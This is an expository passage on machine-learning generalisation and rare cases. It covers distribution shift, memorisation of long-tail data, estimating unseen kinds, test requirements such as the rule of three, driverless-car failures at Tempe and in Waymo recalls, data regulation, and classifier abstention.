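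| Rule | Error in training distribution | Bound for new place | Actual error in new place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go by the animal | 0% | 49% | 0% |
| Go by the background | 1% | 50% | 50% |
| "Cow" if there is a cow or grass | 0% | 49% | 25% |
| "Cow" only if there is a cow on grass | 1% | 50% | 25% |

The bound is exactly right for the background rule, but it is almost the same for the perfect rule, so it is more useful as a warning. A developer can estimate D from unlabelled photographs, since checking whether two rules disagree requires no labels, but needs labels from the new place to estimate λ. λ is large when the labels mean different things in the two places, as they would for the fibreglass cow on a farm and in a picture library. No rule can then do well in both, however much data the developer collects from the farm.

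### The chance of missing a rare kind

Even if the distribution stays the same, random collection can miss a rare kind of input. If a kind of input has frequency p, the probability that n independent random examples include none of it is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p = 1/n, this is about 37%. For example, a developer who collects 10,000 photographs at random has about a 37% chance of getting none of a kind that makes up one in 10,000.

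If a rare case appears in a fraction p of photographs, the developer needs about 3/p photographs for a 95% chance of getting at least one example. When p is 1 in 10,000, that is about 30,000 photographs. A 95% chance of at least ten examples takes about 157,000.

The number of photographs needed also grows with the number of rare kinds. Suppose there are 1,000 rare kinds, each with a frequency of one in 10,000, so that together they make up a tenth of all inputs. A collection of 30,000 photographs will miss about 50 of these kinds on average. For a 95% chance of missing none, about 99,000 photographs are needed.

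Near-duplicates increase the amount of data needed. If a wildlife camera takes five almost identical frames each time, 30,000 frames count as only about 6,000 independent examples, and the chance of missing a kind of photograph that occurs once in 10,000 examples is 55% instead of 5%. Choosing which photographs to label can reduce the labelling work, as the section on interactive learning explains, but the collection must still contain the rare ones.

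### Estimating the share of unseen kinds

Developers rarely know p for the kinds that are missing. The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, gives the total share of the missing kinds without it. It uses the number of singletons, which are kinds that occur exactly once in the data:

share of future inputs that are of an unseen kind ≈ singletons / n

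If a kind of case has frequency p, the probability that it is missing from n examples is (1 − p)ⁿ, so on average it adds p(1 − p)ⁿ to the unseen share, which is the fraction of all cases whose kind is missing from the examples. The probability that it appears exactly once is np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing this by n gives p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, which is almost equal to p(1 − p)ⁿ when p is small. Common kinds add almost nothing to either total, so whatever the frequencies are, the expected unseen share is close to the expected number of kinds that appear exactly once, divided by n.

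If a collection of 1,000 independent wildlife photographs includes 30 species that appear only once, about 3% of future photographs will show a species that is not in the collection. That 3% probably consists of at least ten species, and could consist of hundreds, because any species with a frequency above 0.3% would probably have appeared in the collection already.

Near-duplicates also distort this estimate. If a camera takes five frames of a rare animal's only appearance, the species no longer counts as a singleton, and the estimate comes out too low. The estimate also depends on what counts as a kind. A count by species treats a camel on grass like any other camel, even if that background is rare in the data.

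### Why a learner cannot ignore singletons

Neural networks often fit 95–100% of their training labels, including those of mislabelled images, yet classify only 50–80% of test images correctly. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that fitting outliers can be necessary for the lowest possible error, although the usual advice is to prevent it. His argument applies to data with a long tail, meaning many subpopulations that are each rare but together make up a sizeable share of inputs. These subpopulations can lie within a class. *Long-Tail Theory under Gaussian Mixtures* (2023) gives the example of atypical reviews within the class of negative reviews.

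In Feldman's basic model, inputs come in N kinds, and all inputs of one kind have the same label. Each kind gets its frequency at random from a list. The learner receives n labelled examples. It may also be given the list, but not the frequency of each kind. For many kinds, it can't infer the label without an example of that kind.

Suppose a classifier is trained on 1,000 labelled examples. Half of all inputs come from 500 "atypical" kinds, each with a frequency of one in a thousand, and the other half come from 500,000 "outlier" kinds, each with a frequency of one in a million. About 184 atypical kinds and 500 outlier kinds will appear exactly once in the training data. Learning the label of one of these atypical kinds helps with a thousandth of future inputs, while learning the label of an outlier helps with only a millionth. The classifier has seen each of these 684 kinds only once and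 cannot tell the two groups apart, so it has to fit all 684 to get the benefit of the 184 atypical ones.

The cost of not fitting a singleton is the average frequency of the kinds that appear once. If α is the frequency of a kind chosen at random, the cost is

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

The factor α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹ is proportional to the chance that a kind with frequency α appears exactly once, so the formula gives more weight to the frequencies that singletons are likely to have. Feldman proves that any learner's expected error is at least the best possible error plus τ₁ times the expected number of singletons it gets wrong. In the example above, τ₁ is about 0.27/n, and he calculates that a learner that fits only half of its examples has an error rate more than 13 percentage points above the best possible. A learner given every kind's frequency could skip the outliers, which would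 add at most 1/n, or 0.1 percentage points, to its error.

Feldman also works out a more realistic case, a Zipf distribution, in which the second most common kind is half as frequent as the most common, the third a third as frequent, and so on. With 50,000 kinds and 50,000 examples, about 17% of the examples are singletons, so by the Good–Turing estimate about 17% of future inputs will be of unseen kinds. With ten equally common classes, a guess is wrong nine times in ten, so even the best possible learner has an error rate of about 15%. In this case τ₁ is about 0.47/n, and guessing on the singletons adds 7 percentage points to the error. With two classes, the best possible error is 8.5%, and guessing on the singletons adds 4 percentage points.

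More data reduces the unseen share slowly at first. With the same 50,000 kinds, 100,000 examples would lower it from 17% to about 12%, and 500,000 would lower it to about 2.4%.

Ignoring singletons adds substantial error only if enough kinds have frequencies near 1/n. Feldman shows that the added error is negligible if every kind is either much more common than that or much rarer. He also shows that a learner should fit a singleton even when its label might be wrong, as long as that label is more likely to be right than any other. When a mislabelled example belongs to a well-represented kind, the learner can infer the right label from the other examples, and fitting the wrong one can do harm.

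Developers can't use standard learning bounds to decide how much a network should memorise. These bounds take no account of how often rare cases are likely to occur, so they have to hold even if every singleton (a case with only one labelled example) is a useless outlier. A developer who relied on them would fit none of the singletons.

### What one example leaves open

In Feldman's basic model, one example of a kind is enough to determine the label for all examples of that kind. Real examples also contain accidental details. A photograph of a cow on a beach includes a particular cow, angle and sky, and one photograph isn't enough to tell which of these will recur.

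Brown, Bun and colleagues (2021), in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, studied a task in which each subpopulation has fixed values for a few yes-or-no features and random values for the rest. A learner with only one example from a subpopulation can't distinguish its fixed features from its random ones. They prove that any learner with close to the best possible accuracy must store a large part of the information in its training examples, most of it irrelevant. Their proof assumes that subpopulations are independent, so examples of one don't help with another. They call this a significant simplification for language and images, but they believe a weaker result would hold without it.

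A second example helps because it matches the first on every fixed feature but on only about half of the random ones. Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025) prove in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* that, in this task, each additional example cuts the irrelevant information the learner must store to roughly a quarter of what it was. In another task, where the examples of a subpopulation are scattered around a central point, the amount falls more slowly, in inverse proportion to the number of examples, so ten examples reduce it to a tenth. The number of examples a rare kind needs therefore depends on how its members vary, as well as on how often they occur.

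### Tests on real photographs

Feldman's model can't be checked directly, because nobody knows the true frequencies of subpopulations in a collection of photographs. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested its predictions instead. They define the memorisation of a training example as the probability that a network classifies it correctly after training with it, minus the probability after training without it. Measuring this directly for each of 50,000 images would take millions of training runs, so they trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet and 4,000 on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Each network trained on a random 70% of the images, which let them compare, for any image, the networks that had trained on it with those that had not.

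About 32% of the ImageNet training images had a memorisation value of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of randomly chosen images lowered it by 2.6 points. The memorised images were therefore more useful than average, even though they included outliers and labelling mistakes.

Under this model, memorising an example should also help with test images of the same rare kind. Feldman and Zhang looked for memorised training images whose inclusion in the training set raised the chance of a correct answer on a test image of the same class by at least 15 percentage points. They found 1,641 such pairs of training and test images in ImageNet, involving 1,462 test images (2.92% of the test set). Of these test images, 1,298 depended this strongly on only one training image.

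"What Neural Networks Memorize and Why" reports 1,015 pairs in CIFAR-100, each made up of a training image and a test image it helps the model classify. Removing the training images in these pairs, at most 2% of the training data, lowered accuracy from 72.14% to 45.38% on the paired test images and from 76.06% to 73.52% overall. The paired test images accounted for nearly all of the overall drop, so the removed images were useful almost entirely for classifying a few similar images.

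A reviewer of *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020) for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, objected that many of these similar pictures might be too similar. The pairs with the most influence were nearly always near-duplicates or photographs taken together, which random splitting had divided between the training and test sets. The reviewer doubted that a true outlier would have a match in the test set, and suggested that the theory might matter less for data without such duplicates. The objection has force, but the near-duplicates were mostly among pairs with an influence above 40 points, and more than 80% of pairs fell below that. Feldman and Zhang describe most of those as visually similar but from different sets of photographs. NeurIPS accepted the paper, but its meta-review (2020) described the evidence as "suggestive, but not definitive".

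More recent experiments suggest that the value of memorising depends on the amount of data. Becker and colleagues gave every training image a random extra label and added a small component to the network to predict it. Nothing in an image indicates its random label, so the accuracy of these predictions shows how much the network has memorised. They then trained the network to make these predictions fail. This raised test accuracy on the full ImageNet by 1.5 points, to 68.5%, but lowered it on CIFAR-100 and did not help on small portions of ImageNet. On a version of ImageNet with very unequal class sizes, the network could no longer correctly predict classes with few training images.

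The results for small data sets and rare classes fit Feldman's model well. The gain on full ImageNet seems to contradict it, but the method suppressed memorisation only in the last layer and increased it in some earlier ones. When Becker and colleagues suppressed memorisation in every layer, test accuracy did not improve.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) criticises current research for confusing unusual but valid examples with noise. A method that stops a network from memorising noise may also discard unusual examples that matter for fairness. The paper calls for training methods that separate valid examples from noise. Feldman's argument suggests that a single example often won't contain enough information to tell which it is. A second person could check its label, but that would not show whether similar inputs are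 common enough to matter.

### Measuring coverage

Counting singletons requires a list of kinds, which many data sets lack. Coverage, the extent to which the labelled data include the kinds of input met in use, can also be measured by distance. Asudeh, Shahbazi and colleagues count an input as covered if at least k training examples lie within a chosen distance of it. Points that fail this test form the uncovered region, where a classifier may still be right if examples further away are a good guide. In one experiment, the researchers predicted altitude from longitude and latitude after removing the data for a patch of land where the altitude changes sharply. A gap of the same size on a plain would probably matter much less.

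With two features, Asudeh and colleagues can map the uncovered region exactly, but this becomes impractical as the number of features grows. Suppose every feature runs from 0 to 1 and a developer wants one example in each cell of side 0.1. With d features there are 10ᵈ cells, so two features require 100 examples and ten require 10 billion. Even a small image has thousands of features if each pixel counts as one.

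Pixel-by-pixel distance is also a poor measure of similarity between images, since moving a cow slightly to the left changes many pixels. Developers can instead measure distance using the features a trained network computes, which are fewer and more meaningful. But if the network has learned to detect mainly the background, a camel on grass will be close to hundreds of cows on grass and count as covered.

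A developer can list the factors that might matter, such as animal, background, weather and time of day, and check which combinations the data contain. Ten factors with five values each give 5¹⁰ combinations, or about 9.8 million. But there are only 45 pairs of factors, each with 25 combinations of values, so there are only 1,125 pairs of values to cover. Each photograph covers 45 of these, and a developer who can choose what to photograph can cover all 1,125 with fewer than a hundred photographs.

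Random collection is less efficient because the values are rarely equally common. If 1% of photographs show camels and 1% are taken in snow, and the two are independent, then one photograph in 10,000 shows a camel in snow. By the earlier calculation, a random sample needs about 30,000 photographs to have a 95% chance of including one. If camels are less common in snow than elsewhere, the sample must be larger.

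Checking that every pair is covered would reveal that camels on grass are missing, but it could miss the absence of camels on grass at night. Covering every combination of three values would require examples of 15,000 combinations. Dividing features into ranges can also hide gaps. When Asudeh and colleagues tried this on data with three features, the method labelled more than 58% of the uncovered points as covered, probably because a range can contain plenty of examples without any being close to a given point. None of these methods can find a gap in a factor that nobody listed.

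### When far fewer examples are enough

These counts assume that each cell or combination needs its own example, but often it doesn't, because the correct labels follow a pattern. Suppose the class depends on only one of 1,000 yes-or-no features, and the learner considers only rules of that form. There are then 2,000 possible rules, since each feature can indicate either class. About 1,060 examples are enough to guarantee, with 95% probability, that every rule that fits them all has a risk of at most 1%. Without that restriction on the rules, each of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs could need its own label.

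Similarly, if each value of each factor adds a fixed amount to a score, ten factors with five values each require at most 50 numbers instead of 9.8 million labels. But even this strong assumption does not determine the label for every missing combination. For example, the label for camels on grass is still undetermined, because the animal rule and the rule "cow if there is a cow or grass" can both be written as such scores.

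Structure also limits Feldman's result, since his learner needs an example of each kind only because it can't infer that kind's label from the others. He notes that subpopulations depend on the learning algorithm's representation and need not match human categories. For a network that represents animals separately from backgrounds, cows on grass and cows on beaches might be one subpopulation, so examples of one would help with the other. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that a network can also handle unseen combinations of rare features it has memorised. This would reduce the number of examples needed, but only for combinations whose parts the network has already learned.

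### Rare concepts in pre-training data

Broad pre-training is the most common way to give a network such a representation. It helps more with concepts that occur more often in the pre-training data. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) examines models that are pre-trained on images and text and then classify pictures without further training on the task. Their accuracy on a concept rises roughly with the logarithm of its frequency, so each equal gain in accuracy requires multiplying the number of examples by about the same factor. Accuracy is lowest on concepts that do not occur in the pre-training data.

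Suppose each tenfold increase in examples of a concept adds five percentage points to a classifier's accuracy on it. Going from 10 examples to 1,000 would then add ten points, and so would going from 10,000 to a million. Each early example helps far more than each later one, so a developer gains most by adding examples of rare concepts. Random collection is a very inefficient way to find them. A concept that appears in one image in ten million will appear about 100 times in a billion images. Reaching 1,000 examples would take another nine billion random images, whereas someone who knew which concept was missing would need to collect only 900 photographs of it.

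However, those 900 photographs might not raise accuracy by the expected amount, because the trend comes from comparing different concepts, and common concepts may also be easier to recognise. A concept's frequency is also a poor guide to how often it appears in unusual settings. A pre-training collection could include many photographs of camels and of grass but hardly any of camels on grass. Gaps like this may partly explain why BiT did so much worse on ObjectNet than on ImageNet.

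### Making the missing examples

When photographs of a rare case are hard to find, a developer can generate some, but these synthetic examples can help only if they contain information that the training data lack. Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu use the data processing inequality, which states that processing data cannot add information about anything outside the data. A generator trained only on photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand therefore cannot provide more information about camels on grass than those photographs contain. The extra information has to come from another source, such as a 3D model of a camel, a generator trained on a much larger collection, or the developer's knowledge that changing the background does not change the animal.

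Simulation has worked for at least one wildlife problem. In *Synthetic Examples Improve Generalization for Rare Classes* (2020), a later camera-trap study led by Beery, researchers added simulated images of a rare species to real training data. Errors on that species fell considerably, and fell most when the simulated images varied widely. This gap was easier to fill than one nobody has noticed, because the researchers already knew the species was rare and could model it.

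Synthetic images can also introduce a new shortcut. If every camel on grass in the training data is computer-generated, a network can learn to recognise the rendering style instead of the camel, and may fail on real photographs. Including synthetic cows on grass and synthetic camels on sand would make the style useless as a clue. An image generator trained on web pictures may also produce incorrect images of the concepts that are rare for the classifier, because these are often rare on the web too. Most importantly, the developer has to know which cases to ask for, and cannot learn this from an estimate that 3% of future inputs will be of unseen kinds.

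## How much testing it takes to show reliability on rare cases

Suppose the developer obtains twenty new photographs of camels on grass, and the classifier labels all twenty correctly. This is weaker evidence of reliability than it looks, because a classifier that gets one in ten such photographs wrong would still have about a 12% chance of a perfect score.

### The rule of three

If a classifier's error rate on some group of inputs is p, the probability that it gets through n independent tests without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find out what a clean run proves, the developer can look for the error rate that would produce one only 5% of the time:

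(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Any higher error rate would produce an error-free run less than 5% of the time, so the developer can claim with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The same calculation gave 3/p photographs for finding a rare case, with rare photographs in place of errors.

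Showing that the error rate on photographs of camels on grass is below 1% therefore takes about 300 such photographs, all classified correctly. If they make up one in 10,000 inputs, the developer has to go through about 3 million random photographs to find 300. The developer can't use the classifier to find them, because it may misclassify them as cows.

A single error raises the requirement from 300 photographs to about 470, and two errors raise it to about 630. A classifier can also fail the test despite meeting the target. If its true error rate is 0.5%, half the permitted rate, it has only a 22% chance of classifying 300 photographs without an error. At 0.1% the chance is still only 74%, so a classifier has to be much better than the target to be likely to pass.

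Testing many groups requires more examples of each. If a classifier has an error rate of exactly 1% on each of 1,000 rare groups, it will pass the 300-photograph test on about 49 of them by luck. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1% on all 1,000 groups, the developer needs nearly 1,000 photographs of each, all classified correctly, or almost a million in total.

Developers usually respond to a failed test by adding the failures to the training data and training again. They can no longer use those photographs as test examples. The new classifier may also make errors that the old one did not, so strictly speaking, they have to start the count of test examples again from zero.

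### Hundreds of millions of miles

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their reliability. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports that they used a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles for human drivers. By the rule of three, driverless cars would have to travel 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million, miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are no worse than human drivers. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would take about twelve and a half years to drive that far.

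That only rules out a rate higher than the human one. Measuring a death rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths, because the relative uncertainty of a count shrinks in proportion to one over its square root. At the human rate, 96 deaths would take about 8.8 billion miles of driving. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before the cars went on sale.

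Driverless cars have since covered a comparable distance by carrying paying passengers. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. It says its cars had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, which works out at about 3 crashes instead of 58. Luck can't plausibly explain a gap that large. Serious crashes are much easier to study than deaths because they happen more often. At the human benchmark of 0.21 per million miles, the rule of three requires only about 14 million miles.

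Waymo's record is less informative about deaths, which the company counts together with serious injuries. At Kalra and Paddock's rate, human drivers would have caused only about three deaths in 271.3 million miles. Even a record with no deaths would fall just short of the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated were needed. The national rate is also a rough comparison for a fleet that works mostly in cities.

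These are Waymo's own figures, although Quartz (2026) reports that the research behind the company's comparison has passed peer review. Quartz also reports that analysts object that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. Waymo's human benchmark excludes freeways. The software also changed over the period, so the total covers more than one version.

A good record over all those miles is weak evidence about any particular rare situation. Suppose a car meets a certain kind of road closure once every 10 million miles. The fleet would have met it about 27 times, and even if every car had handled it correctly, the failure rate on such closures could still be as high as one in ten.

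### Finding the groups that fail

A developer can count examples of a rare case they have thought of, such as camels on grass, but data can also contain subsets that nobody has recognised. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this hidden stratification, and a classifier may do much worse on these subsets than on average. They argue that medical imaging is especially prone to this because the list of possible labels is usually incomplete. For example, the label "fracture" covers many visibly different injuries.

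Researchers tried three ways of measuring poor performance on unlabelled subclasses. In schema completion, an expert draws up a fuller list of subclasses and relabels the test images, so that the classifier can be scored separately on, say, subtle hip fractures. In error auditing, a person looks for patterns in the classifier's mistakes, and might notice that most of the collapsed lungs it missed had no chest drain. In algorithmic measurement, a program groups similar images without using subclass labels, and a person examines the groups with high error rates. With these methods, the researchers found differences in performance of up to 20% on clinically important subsets.

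Schema completion can find only the subclasses the expert thinks of, and even a known subclass may be too small to measure well. Subtle fractures were 6% of the hip fractures, so a test set with 1,000 fractures would include about 60 subtle ones. If the classifier caught 54 of those, its true success rate on them could be anywhere from about 80% to 95%.

Later tools automate more of the search by running labelled images through the network, recording the features it computes for each one, and looking for clusters with many errors. A person then has to work out what the images in each of these clusters have in common. The clustering doesn't rely on hospital records, which may not mention the cause of the errors. *Beyond Metadata* notes that failures often occur in groups of images that share technical, anatomical or demographic characteristics, and can come from marks that one hospital's equipment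 leaves on its images.

*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) identifies a weakness in this approach. Training pushes a network to ignore differences that don't matter for the label, such as how a scanner was set up. If the network ignores them imperfectly, they can still cause errors without being visible in its features. For example, a scanner that blurs fine detail might make small fractures look like healthy bone. The missed fractures would then be scattered among the healthy images instead of forming their own cluster.

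The tools can also flag groups whose high error rate is due to chance. Suppose a classifier has the same 5% error rate on every kind of image, and a tool divides 5,000 images into 100 clusters of 50. There is about a 98% chance that at least one cluster will have an error rate of 12% or more. The developer therefore has to check any suspicious cluster against new images of the same kind. Searching the test images also can't reveal a problem with camels on grass if none of the images show one. People can look for such cases deliberately, as the section on interactive learning describes.

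### Accuracy on the line

Testing would take much less work if a classifier's score on ordinary test images also indicated how well it would do elsewhere. There is some evidence that it does. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared many models on the distribution they were trained for and on a different one, and found that the models that did better on the first usually did better on the second. This held for variants of ImageNet and CIFAR-10 (a collection of small photographs), satellite images and wildlife camera photographs.

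The pattern is a straight line only after a change of scale. Researchers convert each accuracy to a z-value, the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the area to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. The relationship is then

z(accuracy in the new place) = a × z(accuracy in the old place) + b

Suppose a is 1 and b is −1. A classifier with 84% accuracy in the old place will have 50% in the new one, and a classifier with 97.7% will have 84%. Both get worse, but the better classifier is still better. A higher score in the old place is therefore a reason to prefer one classifier over another, but it doesn't guarantee that either is good enough in the new place.

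To predict the new accuracy itself, the developer needs a and b, which would normally require labels from the new place. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) estimates them for neural networks without labels, by measuring how often each of many pairs of networks gives the same answer, first on old images and then on new ones. Across eight data sets, whenever the accuracies fell close to a line, the rates of agreement did too, and the two lines had almost the same a and b. When the accuracies did not follow a line, neither did the rates of agreement, so rates that don't follow a line give the developer some warning not to use the method.

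Miller and colleagues found exceptions, with weaker correlations for some artificially distorted versions of CIFAR-10 and for a collection of tissue images. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that the correlation can even become negative, so that the model with the better ordinary score does worse in the new place. Noisy training data and many nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the correct label, are enough to cause this. A model can use nuisance features to fit wrong labels with little loss of accuracy on familiar inputs, but if those features change in the new place, it makes errors there. Sanyal and colleagues proved a lower bound on the resulting error for linear classifiers, and found that shortcuts can have the same effect by outweighing the features that matter.

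A line through models that range from poor to excellent can fit well overall and still be useless for choosing between models whose scores are nearly equal, which is often the choice a developer faces. The fifty ResNet-50 runs of D'Amour and colleagues had almost identical scores on ordinary pictures, so the line can hold even though those scores hardly predicted the runs' scores on distorted pictures.

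The line also relates one average to another, and camels on grass may be too rare to affect either of them much.

### The pedestrian in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The nearest crosswalk was 360 feet away, according to Streetsblog USA. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

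The car's software detected her in time, 5.6 seconds before impact according to Smart Cities Dive's summary of the investigation. It then changed its label for her several times, without settling on "pedestrian", and could not predict her path. It identified her as a bicycle moving into the car's path 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to brake safely. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* quotes investigators as saying that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

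This was partly a classifier failing on an edge case. People walking bicycles across a road at night are uncommon, and this one looked partly like a pedestrian and partly like a bicycle. But not accounting for jaywalkers was a design decision. Even with the correct label, the software might not have predicted that she would keep walking into the car's lane. It also did not need to classify her correctly to slow down for something in the road.

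Several other protections were missing. According to KQED's report on the preliminary findings, the Volvo's built-in emergency braking was disabled. The operator was supposed to take over, but police determined that she was watching a television programme. Five months earlier, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Its test programme also had no formal safety plan. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. More photographs of people with bicycles might have corrected the label, but they would not have fixed these other problems.

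### Robotaxis in closed lanes

The same distinction can be difficult in a commercial service. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, Waymo described thirteen cases of its cars entering construction zones on freeways. In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing the entrance ramps. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles.

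According to the filing, the Phoenix cars did not recognise the closure signs, while the Bay Area cars were either wrongly giving priority to avoiding other hazards, "failing to recognize the construction zone", or both. These faults need different fixes, and Waymo changed both the cars' priorities and their recognition of closures. It also made the cars slow down when they detect that they may be in a construction zone, which helps even when the classifier isn't sure.

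An earlier recall, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), describes a clearer case. An empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected flood water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, but kept driving. It had recognised the edge case but responded badly. As a temporary remedy, Waymo kept its cars off fast roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding.

Five of the Phoenix entries happened on one day, as did all seven in the Bay Area. Cars running the same software are likely to make the same mistake, so if several of them meet the same row of cones, that is closer to one test than to several, whether they pass or fail.

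The freeway update reached every driverless car by 29 June, but TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi* reports eleven more incidents involving closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* reports that California then banned the cars from its freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, Waymo stopped using freeways nationwide and issued another recall in November 2026 without a finished remedy. Waymo said the incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

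Perhaps the summer update fixed the situations seen in the spring, and the autumn closures were different. Either way, the fewer closures the cars met after an update, the weaker the evidence from a period without failures. NHTSA is also investigating Waymo cars that passed stopped school buses, and most of those violations happened after the company said it had deployed a fix.

### What the rules require

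Recalls happen after a problem has appeared on the road. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB asked federal regulators to review automated test vehicles before allowing them onto public roads, as METRO Magazine's *'Inadequate safety culture' to blame for Uber's automated vehicle crash* (2019) reports.

The European Union's AI Act regulates data more directly. Article 10 applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as software for screening job applicants. Their training, validation and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. Developers must consider where and in what circumstances people will use the system, and identify gaps in the data that would prevent compliance. The article does not set a maximum error rate for rare groups or a minimum number of tests.

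These duties do not apply yet. The first were due in August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The Act leaves road vehicles largely to separate legislation, so Article 10 would not directly cover a robotaxi.

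For cars, the closest equivalent is ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022 on the "safety of the intended functionality". It covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, for example because a sensor or classifier doesn't work well enough in some situation. The standard divides situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. The developer has to reduce the risk from known hazards to an acceptable level and search for unknown ones until there is good reason to think the remaining risk is low enough.

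ISO 21448 is voluntary unless a regulator or contract requires it, and developers who follow it set and justify their own targets. If a developer decides that a car may mishandle at most 1% of lane closures, the car would still have to handle about 300 independent closures without a failure to show by testing alone that it meets that target.

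## How a classifier can detect an unfamiliar input and abstain

A classifier can abstain from labelling an unfamiliar input, such as a photograph of a camel on grass when its training data contained none. It can pass the photograph to a person or fall back on a safe default, as a driverless car does when it slows down for something it cannot identify. Abstention prevents errors only on inputs the classifier would otherwise mislabel, and the classifier has to detect those inputs without access to the correct labels.

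### Chow's rule

In 1970, C. K. Chow worked out the best policy for a classifier that knows the probability of each class. Suppose a right answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs 1 and abstaining costs c. If the most likely class has probability p, answering costs 1 − p on average, so the classifier should abstain when

1 − p > c

If one mistake is as bad as 100 requests for human help, the penalty c for abstaining is 0.01, and the classifier should answer only when it is at least 99% sure. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) describes a version in which the penalty can differ between inputs. A hospital might set a higher penalty at night, when few radiologists are on duty.

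*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through the case of two classes with c = 0.2. If the classes are cows and camels, the classifier should answer "cow" if the probability of a cow is above 80%, answer "camel" if it is below 20%, and abstain in between. The classifier only has to determine which side of each threshold the probability is on, so it doesn't have to distinguish 88% from 96%.

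*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. A network that has learned to identify animals by the background may give a camel on grass a 99% probability of being a cow. Its estimated chance of error is then 1%, so it answers instead of abstaining, although it is almost certainly wrong.

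### Confidence far from the data

A network can assign extremely high confidence to its prediction for an input that resembles nothing in the training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved this for networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), a very common type. A ReLU outputs its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise.

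A network computes a score for each class and converts the scores to probabilities with softmax, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. With two classes, the probabilities depend only on the gap between the scores. A gap of 1 gives the leading class 73%, a gap of 5 gives it 99.3%, and a gap of 10 gives it 99.995%.

A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every class score changes at a constant rate as the input moves in a straight line. Multiplying all the values of almost any input by a larger and larger number eventually moves it into a region that it never leaves. Unless two classes have exactly the same weights there, one score's lead over the rest grows without limit, and the probability of that class approaches 100%. Chow's rule therefore won't abstain on such an input, however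 low the developer sets c.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to photographs, because pixel values have a maximum. Hein and colleagues say that the same technique can still produce confident predictions on images, and cite earlier reports of networks that were confident about meaningless pictures. They also prove that an older design, the radial basis function network, gives all classes nearly equal probabilities when an input is far from the training data, so the problem comes from the type of network.

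Their remedy is to train the network on noise images as well, and to penalize it for confidence on those images and on the most misleading images close to them. This greatly reduced confidence on noise and also reduced it somewhat on pictures from unrelated collections, with little change in accuracy on the original task. There is less reason to expect this training to make the network cautious about a camel on grass, because that image consists of familiar parts and looks nothing like noise.

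### Scores for unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution detection scores each input by how much it differs from the training data and flags the input if the score passes a threshold. The simplest method flags inputs for which the network's highest class probability is low.

Another method uses the energy, which depends on the sizes of the class scores as well as the gaps between them:

energy = −ln(e^(score 1) + … + e^(score k))

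Suppose one photograph has scores of 12 for "cow" and 2 for "camel", and another has 5 and −5. The gap is 10 in both cases, so both get a 99.995% probability of being a cow. Their energies are about −12 and −5, and the second photograph's higher energy suggests that it is less familiar.

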